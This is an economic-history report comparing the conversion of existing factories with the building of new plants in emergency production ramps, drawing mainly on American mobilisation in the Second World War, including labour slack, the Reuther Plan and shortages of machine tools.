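# Converting Existing Plants versus Building New Ones in Emergency Production Ramps

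## What a production ramp draws on

A production ramp is a rapid, sustained rise in the output of a particular class of goods. Governments usually start one in an emergency, when they need shells and aircraft for a war or masks and vaccines for a pandemic. The best-known case is the United States in the Second World War. *The Economics of America's World War II Mobilization*, by Losman, Kyriakopoulos and Ahalt, puts war production at 2 percent of the country's total output in 1939, 10 percent in 1941 and 40 percent in 1943.

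American politicians still hold up the Second World War mobilization as a model of how fast an industrial country can build, but it followed a ten-year depression. Hacker (2025), in *Arsenal of Democracy*, notes that the Depression had cut American manufacturing output by a third and that much of the lost capacity was still there, idle, when the orders arrived. It is therefore unclear whether the fastest ramps in history show how quickly industry can be built or how quickly idle industry can be used. The two readings lead to very different forecasts for a country that starts with nearly everyone at work. The industrial expansion that some people expect from AI and robots would probably start under those conditions too.

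### The American ramp in outline

In May 1940, as German forces overran the Low Countries and France, President Franklin Roosevelt declared that the United States would prepare to build 50,000 aircraft a year. British and French orders had already begun to fill American aircraft factories. A $6 billion munitions programme followed in June. It was to equip 1.2 million men and build factories that could equip 4 million.

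The government's lending arm, the Reconstruction Finance Corporation (RFC), set up the Defense Plant Corporation on 22 August 1940 to finance war plants. This subsidiary bought land, buildings and machinery for war production and leased most of the plants to private firms. *Construction Activities of the Reconstruction Finance Corporation*, by RFC chairman Henderson, puts the subsidiary's authorisations at nearly $9 billion by the end of 1945.

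A month after Japan attacked Pearl Harbor on 7 December 1941, Roosevelt's *State of the Union Address* (1942) set production goals of 60,000 aircraft and 45,000 tanks for 1942, and 125,000 aircraft and 75,000 tanks for 1943. Merchant shipyards were to raise output from 1.1 million deadweight tons in 1941 to 6 million in 1942. Ten days after the speech, Roosevelt created the War Production Board, the civilian agency that steered industry for the rest of the war. It did so mainly by allocating scarce metals and by trying, with mixed success, to balance military orders against civilian needs. *Executive Order 9040* (Roosevelt, 1942) gave the board's chairman the powers of the weaker Office of Production Management, which had done the job through 1941.

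Output peaked in 1943 and 1944. In the index that Tassava reproduces, where 1939 equals 100, aircraft production reached 630 in 1941, 1,706 in 1942 and 2,842 in 1943. Munitions production reached 3,803 in 1943 and fell by almost half in 1944.

This ramp took about two years measured from Pearl Harbor to the peak, but at least about three measured from May 1940. Aircraft output in 1941, which the United States spent almost entirely at peace, was already six times its 1939 level. The later sections use time to rate, the time from the decision to produce until output reaches the planned rate. For most American programmes, that period starts well before Pearl Harbor.

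### Old or new plant, idle or busy resources

In this report, *slack* means unemployed workers, and plant that is idle or runs for fewer hours than it could. *Conversion* means retooling an existing factory, idle or busy, to make a different product. A *greenfield plant* is a new factory built on a site with no usable plant. *Diversion* means moving labour, materials or plant from civilian to emergency production, so that fewer civilian goods are made.

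Both existing and new plants can draw on resources that were idle or already in use, and all four combinations occurred during the war. Conversion therefore cannot be equated with using idle resources, or greenfield building with adding extra ones. Some standard definitions encourage this confusion. *Resource Management* (Reed, Dickson and Hodge, 1984), a study of past American mobilisations written for the Federal Emergency Management Agency, describes conversion as applying civilian resources to the war economy, and expansion as constructing new facilities and finding new sources of labour, which ties new buildings to new workers.

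| | Resources idle beforehand | Resources busy beforehand |
|---|---|---|
| **Existing plant** | Half-abandoned federal arsenals, back at work from 1940 | Car factories, fully converted in 1942 |
| **New plant** | Ammunition plants begun in 1940, amid high unemployment | Ford's Willow Run bomber plant, which had to find workers in a tight labour market |

Two decades of thin budgets had run down the arsenals, the Army's own weapons factories. Hacker reports that in 1939 about 80 percent of their machine tools were more than 18 years old. A senator who toured them in early 1940 thought they looked as if they had been abandoned twenty years earlier. Restarting idle arsenal machinery deprived few civilians of anything, but the Army estimated that the arsenals could meet at most 5 percent of its wartime needs.

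The car factories were already busy, having made almost three million cars in 1939. Their owners were reluctant to convert because they did not want to lose the market to any competitor that kept making cars. Tassava dates the industry's full conversion to 1942 and its first substantial contribution to aircraft production to 1943. Using these factories to make engines and tanks meant giving up cars they would otherwise have produced.

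Ammunition required new construction because commercial factories could not easily switch to making or loading explosives. The Army's Ordnance Department had 22 plants under construction by the end of 1940, a year in which roughly one American worker in seven had no job. The plants were government-owned and contractor-operated, meaning that the government paid for the factory and a private firm ran it. Some operators, such as Quaker Oats and Procter & Gamble, had no background in explosives. The new plants could therefore draw on unemployed workers, at least for ordinary labour. Their managers came from existing firms, and Hacker attributes the plants' quick start to that existing pool of skilled managers and workers.

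Willow Run shows the difficulty of staffing a new plant when the economy has little slack. Ford built it in 1941 because car factories lacked the floor space to assemble bombers, and equipped it with 1,600 machine tools and 7,500 jigs and fixtures (the devices that hold a part and guide the tool). It then had to find workers while national unemployment was falling below 2 percent. Reed and colleagues list local labour shortages and heavy migration towards the new plants among the drawbacks of relying on construction.

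Roughly, whether the plant already exists affects how long the ramp takes, and whether the resources were idle affects what everyone else gives up. An existing plant may save less time than this suggests, however. The president of General Motors said early in the war that to convert one of its factories "you move everything out and start with blank space", and that most of the line would then consist of new special-purpose machines. Reed and colleagues conclude that almost any conversion contains some expansion.

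Henderson reports that the Defense Plant Corporation authorised $5.8 billion for machinery and equipment, but only $3.0 billion for construction. Some of that machinery went into factories that private firms already owned. Both converted and new plants needed machine tools, the powered machines that cut or shape metal parts, and a converted factory could wait just as long for them as a new one.

Reed and colleagues rank the sources of extra output by how little they disrupt the rest of the economy, rather than by speed. Fuller use of existing defence lines comes first, followed by idle resources, new capacity, conversion and finally diversion. New capacity ranks ahead of conversion because a new tank plant lets the car factory keep making cars, but this holds only while builders, steel and machine tools are easy to get. Reed and colleagues also warn that expansion usually takes more investment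 than conversion for the same capacity, and that it relies on construction and machine-tool firms, which are the most likely to be overstretched early on.

### Where each source enters the sum

The sources are easier to keep apart with a piece of bookkeeping:

**emergency output = plant stock × share of available hours run × output per plant-hour × share devoted to emergency goods**

or *E = K × h × q × s*. For the units to work, count the plant stock *K* as the plant-hours it would supply if every factory ran around the clock. The equation is true by definition, so it cannot explain anything by itself. Its use is that it forces one to say where each source of output comes in.

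Greenfield plants raise *K*. Bringing idle machines back or adding a second shift raises *h*. Practice on the job, better layouts and simpler designs raise *q*. Conversion and diversion raise *s*. A single decision can change several terms. Retooling an idle factory raises both *h* and *s*, while retooling a busy one raises *s* but lowers *h* while the line is down. Diversion can also create slack. When the government cut off materials to civilian producers before it had defence orders to give them, their workers lost their jobs, which Reed and colleagues note was called "priorities unemployment" at the time.

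*h* differs from the more familiar capacity utilisation, which is actual output as a share of what existing plant could sustainably produce. By that measure, a factory that nobody expects to run at night can count as nearly full on one shift, even though it is idle for three-quarters of the week.

Labour has no term of its own, which may seem strange. Losman and colleagues attribute the wartime rise in output to idle labour and capital coming into use, a bigger stock of physical capital, workers moving out of farming, housewives joining the labour force, and higher productivity. Several of those are about people. They enter through *h*, because a plant-hour happens only if there is a crew to work it:

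**plant-hours run = the smaller of (plant-hours available) and (worker-hours available ÷ crew size)**

If a shortage of workers is limiting output, adding plants won't raise it, and the same is true of adding workers when plant capacity is the limit. Parts and materials can also limit output. This is why a one-shift factory cannot simply triple its output by going to three shifts. In the 1980s defence industry, Reed and colleagues found plants whose general equipment ran 40 hours a week while a few expensive machines, such as the precision grinders used for aerospace bearings, already ran close to full time. Those machines would have become bottlenecks almost at once in a ramp. Most of the prime contractors also depended on parts from other firms, and trained workers were scarce.

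Roosevelt's address of January 1942 covers most of the equation. He wanted workers to keep the fires burning day and night (*h*) and to turn out more in a day's work (*q*), and he wanted "every available plant and tool" converted and metals diverted from civilian use (*s*). He did not mention new factories. By then, on Hacker's figures, the War Department had finished 57 percent of its new plant construction. Still, Henderson's figures show that the Reconstruction Finance Corporation authorised $2.6 billion for plants and equipment in the first quarter of 1942, more than in any other quarter of the war.

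### A worked example

Two hypothetical economies differ only in slack. The numbers here are invented. Each economy starts with 100 identical plants that can run up to 160 hours a week. Each plant runs one 40-hour shift a week in the slack economy and two in the busy one. Both economies then ramp up production and reach the same final state.

| | Slack economy, before | Busy economy, before | Either economy, after |
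|---|---|---|---|
| Plants | 100 | 100 | 125 |
| Hours run per week, out of 160 | 40 | 80 | 80 |
| Units per plant-hour | 10 | 10 | 12 |
| Total weekly output | 40,000 | 80,000 | 120,000 |
| Share devoted to emergency goods | 5% | 5% | 60% |
| Emergency output | 2,000 | 4,000 | 72,000 |
| Civilian output | 38,000 | 76,000 | 48,000 |

Emergency output rises 36-fold in the slack economy (1.25 × 2 × 1.2 × 12) and 18-fold in the busy one, where the hours term does not change. The bigger difference is in civilian supply (bottom row), which rises by 10,000 units a week in the slack economy and falls by 28,000 in the busy one. Both economies built the same 25 plants and made the same gain in productivity, so an observer who looked only at the construction sites would see no difference.

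Suppose each shift at each plant needs 100 workers. Plants in the slack economy go from 10,000 workers to 25,000, and can hire the extra 15,000 from people without jobs. Plants in the busy economy need only 5,000 more, but have to hire them from other jobs or from outside the labour force.

The largest factor in both cases is the share of output in emergency goods, which rises twelvefold, mostly because it started so low. If the slack economy had begun with 1 percent of its output in emergency goods, the same final 72,000 units would be a 180-fold rise. The wartime aircraft and munitions indexes have this problem. A country that makes very little ammunition in 1939 will show a very large increase by 1943, whichever sources it draws on.

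How much of the ramp is credited to new plants also depends on what is measured. The 25 new plants increased the manufacturing sector's plant stock by a quarter, but if they made only emergency goods, they would produce 24,000 of the 72,000 emergency units, or one third. In a narrower category, such as smokeless powder or shell loading, almost the entire wartime increase would count as new plant, even though many of the workers could have been unemployed the year before.

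## Putting idle workers and idle machines to use

By the standard count, American unemployment fell from 14.6 percent of the civilian labour force in 1940 to 1.2 percent in 1944, or from 8.1 million people to 0.7 million in Tassava's figures. The 1940 figure includes 2.8 million people who had jobs on federal relief projects, mostly in construction, under agencies such as the Works Progress Administration. Darby (1975), in *Three-and-a-Half Million U.S. Employees Have Been Mislaid*, recalculated the series with these workers counted as employed, which lowers the 1940 rate to 9.6 percent.

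| Year | Standard series | Darby's series | Emergency workers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1939 | 17.2% | 11.3% | 3.2 million |
| 1940 | 14.6% | 9.6% | 2.8 million |
| 1941 | 9.9% | 6.0% | 2.2 million |
| 1942 | 4.7% | 3.1% | 0.9 million |
| 1943 | 1.9% | 1.8% | 0.1 million |
| 1944 | 1.2% | 1.2% | none |

The two series measure different things. Statisticians in the 1930s wanted to know how many normal jobs the economy would have to create to get out of the Depression, and they did not consider relief jobs normal. Darby uses the modern definition of unemployment, which counts people who lack work and are looking for it. He points out that emergency workers worked 24 to 40 hours a week at competitive hourly wages. Their total earnings for 1940, though, were less than half those of the average full-time employee.

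The choice of series affects how much slack the economy had when the ramp began and what the country gave up by using it. The standard series counts someone who left a relief project for a shell factory as previously idle, so the country gave up nothing, while Darby's counts that person as employed, so the country gave up whatever they had been building. Darby also thought that relief work had crowded out private jobs and ordinary state and local construction. If so, the economy of 1940 was closer to full employment than it looked. *Three-and-a-Half Million Workers Never Were Lost* (1978), a reply to Darby, uses historical and statistical evidence to reject the idea that relief work fully displaced other jobs.

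The standard series seems the better guide to how many workers a ramp could call on. Gordon and Krenn (2014), in *The End of the Great Depression 1939-41*, note that relief workers eagerly took better-paid private jobs as the expansion sped up, and the relief rolls had almost emptied by 1943. Neither series includes people who were not looking for work in 1940 but would have taken a good job, and they turned out to be the larger reserve.

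### Where the added workers came from

Between April 1940 and April 1945, the number of Americans at work or in uniform rose by 19.4 million. Long (1952), in *The Labor Force in Mobilization*, attributes 7.9 million to lower unemployment and 11.5 million to growth in the labour force. Population growth would have supplied only 3.0 million of that growth. The other 8.5 million were people who would normally have stayed out of the labour force.

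| Year to April | Rise in employment, military included | From the unemployed | From labour force growth | Added to the armed forces | Rise in civilian employment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1941 | 3.5 | 2.0 | 1.5 | 1.0 | 2.5 |
| 1942 | 5.8 | 3.3 | 2.5 | 1.6 | 4.2 |
| 1943 | 6.5 | 2.1 | 4.4 | 5.4 | 1.1 |
| 1944 | 2.3 | 0.3 | 2.0 | 2.6 | −0.3 |
| 1945 | 1.3 | 0.2 | 1.1 | 1.2 | 0.1 |
| Total | 19.4 | 7.9 | 11.5 | 11.8 | 7.6 |

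The armed forces took slightly more people than the labour force gained. The civilian labour force therefore shrank a little, and civilian employment could rise only because unemployment fell. In that accounting sense, new entrants made up for the soldiers, and the unemployed supplied the net gain in civilian workers. (Individuals did not sort themselves so neatly. Plenty of unemployed men must have gone into the army, and plenty of women into factories.)

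Civilian employment rose by 6.7 million in the two years to April 1942, but by only 0.9 million in the three years after that. Munitions output was about nine times as high in 1943 as in 1941, on the index that Tassava reproduces. Extra civilian workers can explain very little of that increase.

Much of the labour behind the later increase came from other jobs. Higgs (1992) tabulates the share of the total labour force in defence work, which includes soldiers, civilian employees of the military and workers in the supply industries, in *Wartime Prosperity?*. This share rose from 8.5 percent in fiscal 1941, which ended that June, to 39.4 percent in fiscal 1943. Over the same two years, unemployment fell by 9 percentage points and the share in non-defence jobs fell by almost 22. The fall in non-defence jobs therefore accounted for over two-thirds of the shift into defence work, measured in shares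 of a growing labour force. A year earlier, falling unemployment had accounted for slightly more than half of a much smaller shift.

Higgs himself argues instead that conscription made the fall in unemployment inevitable, whatever else the government did. By his count, the armed forces grew by 10.9 million between 1940 and 1944, while unemployment fell by 7.5 million on the standard series or 4.6 million on Darby's.

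Military recruitment explains the fall in unemployment better for the later years than for the earlier ones. By April 1942 unemployment had already fallen by 5.3 million, while the armed forces had taken only 2.6 million people. Even if every recruit had been unemployed, or had left a job that an unemployed person then filled, recruitment would account for about half of the fall. In the following year the armed forces took 5.4 million people, more than the number still unemployed when that year began.

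Women made up a large part of the new entrants. *Allocating Labor Supply*, a chapter of the government's official history of the war administration, reports that the number of women in the labour force rose from 13.8 million in July 1940 to 18.7 million in July 1943. It attributes the increase to high wages, jobs that employers had not offered women before, and the disruption of family life as men left for the forces. More people under 18 also went to work. Most people were responding to the jobs and wages on offer, and government recruiters had little to do with the increase, at least until 1943.

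Mason and Bossie (2020), in *Public Spending as an Engine of Growth and Equality*, use a narrower total of about 13 million additional people in the armed forces, war manufacturing and civilian government. They find similar proportions, with about 5 million coming from unemployment and 8 million from higher labour force participation. They conclude that the size of the labour force responds to demand much more than economists usually assume. It clearly did in this case, but a world war with a draft is an unusual source of demand.

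Farms supplied fewer people than one might expect. Mason and Bossie put the net movement out of agriculture at under a million. Long finds that agriculture lost almost half a million people between 1939 and 1941 and that the number changed little in the next two years, when draft boards deferred farm workers wholesale. Still, the official history describes a strong flow from farms and small towns into war production centres through 1941 and 1942. This flow mattered a great deal to a shipyard that had run out of workers in its own town, even if it added little to the national total.

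Longer hours added labour without adding workers. By the autumn of 1943, the factory working week was about eight hours longer than before the war, a length that employers and government agencies regarded as the limit for efficient production. Adding eight hours to a 40-hour week provides as much extra labour time as hiring a fifth more workers, without the need to house or train them. In what Mason and Bossie call a very rough estimate, the economic historian Hugh Rockoff attributes 20 percentage points of the whole economy's nearly 80 percent growth in output between 1939 and 1944 to longer hours, and another 20 to higher employment. Unemployment figures do not measure the labour gained from longer hours.

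### Running the same plant for longer

Idle plant capacity is harder to measure. Gordon and Krenn could compare output with capacity in 1940 and 1941 for only one important industry, steel. American steelmakers used 20 percent of their capacity in 1932 and 72 percent in 1937. The figure fell to 39.6 percent in the recession of 1938, then rose to 82.1 percent in 1940 and 97.3 percent in 1941. It stayed between 95 and 98 percent until 1944.

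Steel output rose by 71 percent between 1939 and 1941 on Tassava's index, but by only another 18 percent between 1941 and 1943. So about 70 percent of the wartime increase had happened by the end of 1941, largely because companies relit furnaces they already had. Gordon and Krenn retell the story of a Pittsburgh woman who saw smoke behind her house in December 1939. She had not known there was a steel mill there, because it had stood cold for ten years.

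Steel furnaces generally run day and night, so slack in steel meant cold furnaces. In a factory that cuts or assembles metal, it is more likely to mean empty evenings and weekends. There are two ways to fill them, and they draw on labour differently. Suppose a plant runs one 40-hour shift a week with 100 workers:

- If the shift lengthens to 48 hours, the machines run 20 percent longer and the firm hires nobody.
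- If the firm also adds a second 48-hour shift, the machines run 96 hours a week, or 2.4 times as long as at the start, with twice as many workers.
- A third shift of the same length would bring the total to 144 hours out of the 168 in a week, with three times as many workers.

All of this raises *h*, the share of available hours run, and it is fast because the firm doesn't have to wait for new buildings or machines. But the second crew needs its own foremen and skilled machinists, and the plant needs more than twice as much metal. In 1940 these were much harder to find than labourers, whom a firm could hire from the relief rolls.

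Machine-tool makers were the first to run out of idle capacity. *Fortune* magazine described them as close to capacity in April 1940, and by January 1941 they were running 24 hours a day, seven days a week. A plant already running around the clock can raise production only by adding machines or increasing output per hour. The rest of manufacturing had more spare capacity, but without capacity figures for other industries, we can't tell from this evidence how much of the wartime increase came from additional shifts.

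Some idle factories had to be re-equipped before they could be used. Continental Motors, a nearly defunct car company, had a large unused factory when it signed a contract in September 1940 to adapt an aircraft engine for tanks. The factory could not make tank engines without new equipment, and the government paid for the entire refit.

### Idle workers in some towns, shortages in others

The national unemployment rate averages over people who could not easily replace each other. In 1940 and 1941 the early programmes mostly needed construction workers. Gordon and Krenn say that building camps for a million draftees created 400,000 construction jobs, more than 1 percent of all employment in 1940. Long finds that between 1939 and 1941 employment rose by nearly two-thirds in contract construction, by a quarter in manufacturing and by less than a tenth in trade, mining and services. Most of the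 relief programmes' spending also went to construction, so the idle workforce was probably better suited to construction than to machine work.

Skilled metalworkers ran short while millions were still unemployed. Employers responded partly by redesigning the work. They promoted experienced workers, split a machinist's job into simpler operations, and trained newcomers to do one or two of them. They then needed more semi-skilled workers and fewer machinists, who take years to train. Long judges that labour in general was not the critical shortage at this stage. Materials, machine tools, components, freight cars and housing in the defence areas were scarcer.

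Concentrating work in a few places made things worse. By May 1941 one company in Springfield, Vermont, a town of 5,000 people, was making about 5 percent of the country's machine tools, and anxious customers had filled both of the town's hotels. On a much larger scale, the armed services crowded contracts and new plants into the Pacific coast and parts of the Northeast.

In October 1942, the War Production Board told the armed services to consider local labour supply when they placed contracts. According to the official history, this had little effect because buyers cared more about price, delivery dates and keeping their usual suppliers. It adds that in 1941 and 1942 officials could not get serious consideration for proposals to place work where labour was plentiful, because the labour shortage had not yet appeared.

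As a result, plants hired many people but their workforces grew rather little. A total of 250,000 people worked at Boeing's Seattle plant between June 1940 and June 1943, but it had only 39,000 workers at the end of that period. In manufacturing as a whole, about 8 percent of workers left their jobs in September 1943 alone. Many migrants to the Pacific coast quit after a short time because housing and local services were poor. Industries with low pay or bad conditions, such as foundries, textile mills and lumber camps, could not keep enough workers to meet their production targets.

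Some towns also suffered "priorities unemployment" in 1941, as civilian factories lost their materials before they had defence orders. Aircraft production took so much aluminium that makers of kettles, zippers and car pistons got only what was left. In July 1941 the director of the federal price-control office warned that sudden cuts in aluminium were bankrupting firms, and that whole communities were losing the payrolls they depended on.

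The authorities announced a 20 percent cut in car production in May 1941, raised it to half in the autumn, and in October halted construction that they considered non-essential. Joiner and Welner, in a wartime survey for the federal Bureau of Employment Security, noted that registrations for work at public employment offices had dropped markedly in late 1940, but that registrations of women rose in 1941 as consumer-goods industries laid them off. Some of that year's unemployed had therefore lost their jobs because of the ramp itself, not the Depression.

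### When the slack ran out

Gordon and Krenn argue that parts of industry had already hit their limits by the middle of 1941, and that total output reached its normal capacity a few weeks before Pearl Harbor, even though 5.6 million people were unemployed that year on the standard series.

They first built quarterly output figures, because annual ones hide changes within 1941. To estimate potential output, meaning what the economy could produce under normal peacetime conditions, they drew a line of roughly steady growth through 1913, 1924, 1928, 1950 and 1954. They left out 1941 to avoid assuming that output was at its potential that year. Actual output was about 22 percent below the line in early 1939, 3.1 percent below it in the third quarter of 1941, and 0.3 percent above it in the fourth. The gap also tracked the share of the population in work, which they had not used to draw the line.

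Gordon and Krenn then estimated the fiscal multiplier, which is how much total output rises for each extra dollar of government spending. When government spending rises, private spending also rises if the multiplier is above 1 and falls if it is below 1. Their model predicts government spending, private spending and three monetary variables from the past values of all five. They compared its forecast without any surprises after early 1940 with one that included the unexpected jump in government spending. Up to mid-1941, the multiplier averages 2.5 (1.8 on their own data and 3.2 on another economist's). Extending the period to the end of 1941 lowers it to 0.9 on both datasets. They interpret the drop as the point where military orders stopped drawing in idle resources and started displacing private purchases.

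I would put less weight on the multiplier than they do.

They acknowledge that part of the drop comes from bookkeeping, because when the government paid for a private firm's new plant, the national accounts recorded government spending instead of private investment. Tax rises in 1940 and 1941 also lowered the estimates. The physical evidence is more direct. Steel was running at 97 percent of capacity, machine-tool makers could not add any more hours, and purchases of consumer durables fell in the second half of 1941 even though car dealers could have sold more cars than they received.

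Mason and Bossie give the opposing view, which goes back to John Kenneth Galbraith, the economist who ran wartime price control. Prices rose 9.3 percent in 1941, on the measure Gordon and Krenn use. Galbraith thought this came from shortages of a few key inputs, while much of the country's labour and capital was still idle. If so, cutting total demand would have been a mistake, because it would have left those resources unused. The better response was to ration the scarce inputs, control their prices and invest in making more of them.

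The two sides disagree less about the facts of 1941 than this suggests. Gordon and Krenn themselves say that the economy had more workers than jobs, while a growing part of manufacturing had more orders than it could fill. The two sides differ over how to treat a bottleneck. Mitchell (1943), in *Wartime "Prosperity" and the Future*, observed that the factor limiting a war effort shifts from month to month, and that breaking one bottleneck exposes another that was thought to be looser. On that view, the limits of 1941 were real but temporary. Output kept rising for three more years, by about half on official figures that Higgs disputes. Gordon and Krenn's line therefore marks a peacetime norm, not a ceiling. But exceeding it required new plant, longer hours, millions of extra entrants to the labour force and a halt to car production, none of which counts as using up the slack of 1940.

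Evidence on jobs is consistent with the easy gains from hiring idle workers ending early. The economist Gillian Brunet studied war contracts from 1940 to 1945. Her results, quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Did World War II pull America out of the Great Depression?* (2024), show that each extra dollar of war spending raised personal income by only 34 cents over two years, and each additional year of employment cost about $405,000 in 2015 prices. She cautions that the income figure may considerably understate the effect on total output. Since most of the spending came after 1941, her averages mainly describe an economy that had already put most of its unemployed to work.

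Slack ran out at different times for different resources. Machine-tool makers had no spare hours left by January 1941, and steelmakers had almost no spare capacity by that spring. Unemployment averaged 4.7 percent in 1942 on the standard series and 3.1 percent on Darby's, both below the roughly 5 percent that Darby took as normal, so 1942 is a reasonable date for full employment in the everyday sense. According to the official history, the wider labour reserve was not fully mobilised until the autumn of 1943, when 780,000 people were unemployed and door-to-door recruiting campaigns found almost nobody else willing to take a job. For most of 1941 and 1942, a new or converted war plant outside the most crowded areas could still find workers if it could get machines and metal.

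## Retooling factories that made civilian goods

Carmakers were the most valuable target for officials who wanted to convert civilian industry, but they had little reason to volunteer. *Arsenal in Transition* (Wanek, 2026) reports that the industry employed 516,000 people and that its sales rose from 2 million cars in 1938 to 3.8 million in 1941. The government was asking the companies to stop making their main product just as demand had recovered. Carmakers also used more steel, rubber, nickel and lead in 1940 than any other civilian industry, so halting car production would free materials as well as factories.

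A full conversion has about eight steps. The firm stops making the old product, clears the floor, decides which machines it can keep, orders the rest, redesigns the new product for mass production, retrains its workers, starts up, and works towards the planned rate. Some steps can overlap. For instance, toolmakers can prepare for the new product while the old line is still running. But a line needs nearly all its machines before it can run at full rate, so one late step can waste the time saved on the others.

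### A plan to convert without stopping

In December 1940 Walter Reuther, who ran the General Motors department of the United Automobile Workers union, proposed that carmakers build 500 fighter planes a day on machines they were not using, without first stopping car production. *Reuther Plan; FDR Library and National Archives Files* (Reuther, 1940) contains the proposal.

Reuther argued that the car industry, which was making about 4 million cars a year, could make 8 million if it ran at full capacity all year. By his figures, Dodge could have built a year's output in 111 working days.

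Much of this idle capacity was seasonal. Carmakers ran at 80 to 90 percent of capacity for a few months a year, then cut their schedules or closed plants. Even at the peak of the season, Chevrolet made 347 engines an hour with capacity for 470, so about a quarter of its engine capacity was idle all year. The rest was idle only in the slow months. To use it for aircraft, the company would have had to spread car production evenly over the year, as Reuther proposed.

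Carmakers were selling plenty of cars, but they ran their machines for far fewer hours than they could have.

Reuther also wanted the companies to skip their 1942 models. That would free 12,000 to 15,000 skilled mechanics to make the new dies, jigs and fixtures needed to adapt existing machines to aircraft parts. He thought the conversion would take six months, compared with at least 18 for a new plant. A new plant would also have to wait for machines from an overloaded machine-tool industry, and these often duplicated machines standing idle in Detroit.

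The main reply came from William Knudsen, a former president of General Motors who was now directing industrial production for the government. He was willing to use carmakers. Time's *Aircraft Big Bill Speaks* describes him telling 69 car-industry executives in the autumn of 1940 that they would make parts for 12,000 extra bombers. *The Strange Story of the Reuther Plan* (Clark, 1942) recounts Knudsen's meeting with Reuther in March 1941. The two men hardly disagreed about wings and fuselages, but Knudsen insisted that very few existing plants could make parts for aircraft engines. Charles Kettering, the head of research at General Motors, had made a similar case about tanks in the press, saying they "are different, so the plants must be different".

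The aircraft manufacturers' association made a weaker objection to Reuther's plan. It estimated the labour and floor space required for 500 planes a day by multiplying what was needed to build one largely by hand. Clark points out that Reuther proposed using the car industry's methods because they need less of both.

Still, Clark thought the figure of 500 a day was ridiculous, because Detroit lacked some of the key machine tools and skills in late 1940. The later record supports him. A press report from that month, *Serious Study*, put the plan's output at about 150,000 planes a year. At that rate, carmakers would have matched the whole of American aircraft production from July 1940 to July 1945, which was 296,429 planes, in about two years. (The comparison is a little unfair, since many of the real aircraft were much larger than fighters.)

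Reuther's best evidence was that Cadillac's Detroit plant was already making some of the most difficult parts of an aircraft engine on retooled car machinery. This showed that some machines could do the work, but not how many. He suggested that he and Knudsen walk through a car plant and count the ones that could. Knudsen said he lacked the authority to arrange it, so they agreed that Reuther would study an engine's blueprints instead. They later disagreed about who should supply the blueprints, and ten months afterwards Reuther still had not seen them. Nobody seems to have counted the machines, which could have settled the argument.

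### Stopping the old product

In April 1941 Knudsen, by then running the Office of Production Management, asked carmakers to cut production by 20 percent for six months from August. Ford, General Motors and Chrysler accepted cuts of 21.5 percent, medium-sized companies 15 percent, and the smallest none. They measured the cuts against the previous 12 months, a period of record production, so they lost few sales.

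The office responsible for prices and civilian supply then announced a compulsory cut of 50 percent without consulting Knudsen's staff. After a dispute between the two agencies, Knudsen ordered a cut of 43 percent for the year from August 1941 to July 1942. Wanek notes that the figure is 50 percent in one official wartime history, which would fit accounts of the government halving car production. The cut came too late to reduce production much in 1941. According to Clark, civilian car production that year was the second highest in the industry's history.

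Officials hesitated to stop civilian production because they feared throwing people out of work before defence contracts could employ them. The fear was reasonable, since an early stop frees toolmakers, materials and floor space but leaves most of the workforce idle until the new machines arrive. Waiting keeps people at work but delays the conversion.

The War Production Board's *Converting Industry* (1942), the transcript of a conference for trade editors that February, records one possible compromise. The head of the board's industry branches suggested that a company with a definite date for starting war work could make peacetime goods until then, mostly from parts it already had. This would keep its workforce together without using much scarce metal. He added that companies had generally not brought the board carefully worked-out plans of this kind.

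The government took about 20 months after Roosevelt's call for 50,000 aircraft in May 1940 to decide to end car production, but then ended it within weeks. The Office of Production Management froze car sales on 1 January 1942. At its first meeting later that month, the War Production Board ruled that companies had to stop making cars once they had filled their January quotas. *The Auto Industry Goes to War* dates the complete halt from February 1942 to October 1945.

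### How much of the industry could convert

Early estimates of how much of the car industry's plant could switch to defence work ran from 15 to 50 percent, with the industry's own figures at the low end. In October 1941 the automotive engineer Alex Taub told a congressional committee that carmakers had offered only 10 or 15 percent the previous December. He said they now freely admitted to 50 percent, and perhaps 70 percent in some areas.

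The factories cannot have changed that much in ten months, but the government was now cutting car production, so the machines were less needed for making cars. Under Secretary of War Robert Patterson later testified that carmakers had given the government inaccurate figures early on. Wanek finds no direct evidence that they did so deliberately. But the Senate committee that heard Patterson observed that the companies changed their position only after the restrictions had made car production impossible.

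The estimates probably also measured different things. A low figure is plausible for the share of machines that could make aircraft-engine parts while car production continued, but 50 percent may be too low for the share of the industry's floor space, machinery and workforce that could make any military product once car production had ended. Neither figure measures how much equipment could switch to war work without new tooling.

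Donald Nelson, who later chaired the War Production Board, testified to the same committee as Taub and gave another reason for the estimates to rise. He said that people would completely change their ideas about using present machines instead of buying new ones when they saw the size of the new defence programme. A company with a modest order can wait for the ideal machine, but a huge national programme makes ideal machines scarce, so slower, adapted ones become worth using.

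Before Pearl Harbor, carmakers generally preferred new buildings, and by October 1941 they planned to do 62 percent of their defence work in plants that the government was paying for. According to *Expansion of Aircraft Production*, in The Army Air Forces in World War II, the carmakers' own reluctance, resistance from aircraft companies, and the economic cost of a sudden switch had limited the industry's role in aircraft production until then. The aircraft companies did not want to compete with the carmakers after the war. Reed and colleagues report that these companies dropped their opposition only after carmakers promised to stay out of the peacetime aircraft market.

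### Waiting for machine tools

In 1940 most of the machine tools used in American industry came from about 200 firms that averaged fewer than 100 employees each. That implies a combined workforce of under 20,000, less than 4% of the car industry's. Orders from carmakers alone were very large for an industry of that size. Ford had to design 8,128 new machine tools to make aircraft engines, and Chrysler needed over 7,000 for its own engine contract.

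Machines took six to twelve months to arrive. A complete line usually took closer to twelve, because one missing machine can stop the flow of parts. If a line needs 300 different machines and they arrive evenly between months six and twelve, half are on the floor by month nine, but the line is not complete until month twelve. In practice a firm can do some operations on slower general-purpose machines or subcontract them, though this reduces output.

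The order in which firms signed contracts lengthened the delay. A manufacturer usually ordered its tools only after settling the main contract for the finished weapon, so many orders reached the toolmakers when the tools were already needed. Toolmakers could have built standard machines in advance, but they feared customers would cancel. They were also reluctant to expand, since a factory built for a short boom could bankrupt them when the boom ended.

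The Defense Plant Corporation took over this risk by ordering tools for a pool before it knew which contractors would need them. Toolmakers were guaranteed a sale, and contractors could draw on machines that were already built or on order. The corporation made its first large purchase, of $235 million, in May 1941, and its orders peaked at $1.36 billion in 1942. Deliveries took six to twelve months, so tools from the first purchase would have arrived between November 1941 and May 1942. An earlier start would have helped a good deal.

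Officials also searched for machine tools that factories already had. Some owners hoarded them, leaving them unused or on low-priority work while other plants waited. By February 1942 the War Production Board was warning that conversions would have to proceed with practically no additional tools of the critical types, because other plants had already claimed them. Its staff tried to assemble workable sets from machines at several companies. This was slow because the machines had to match in size, precision and speed as well as in type.

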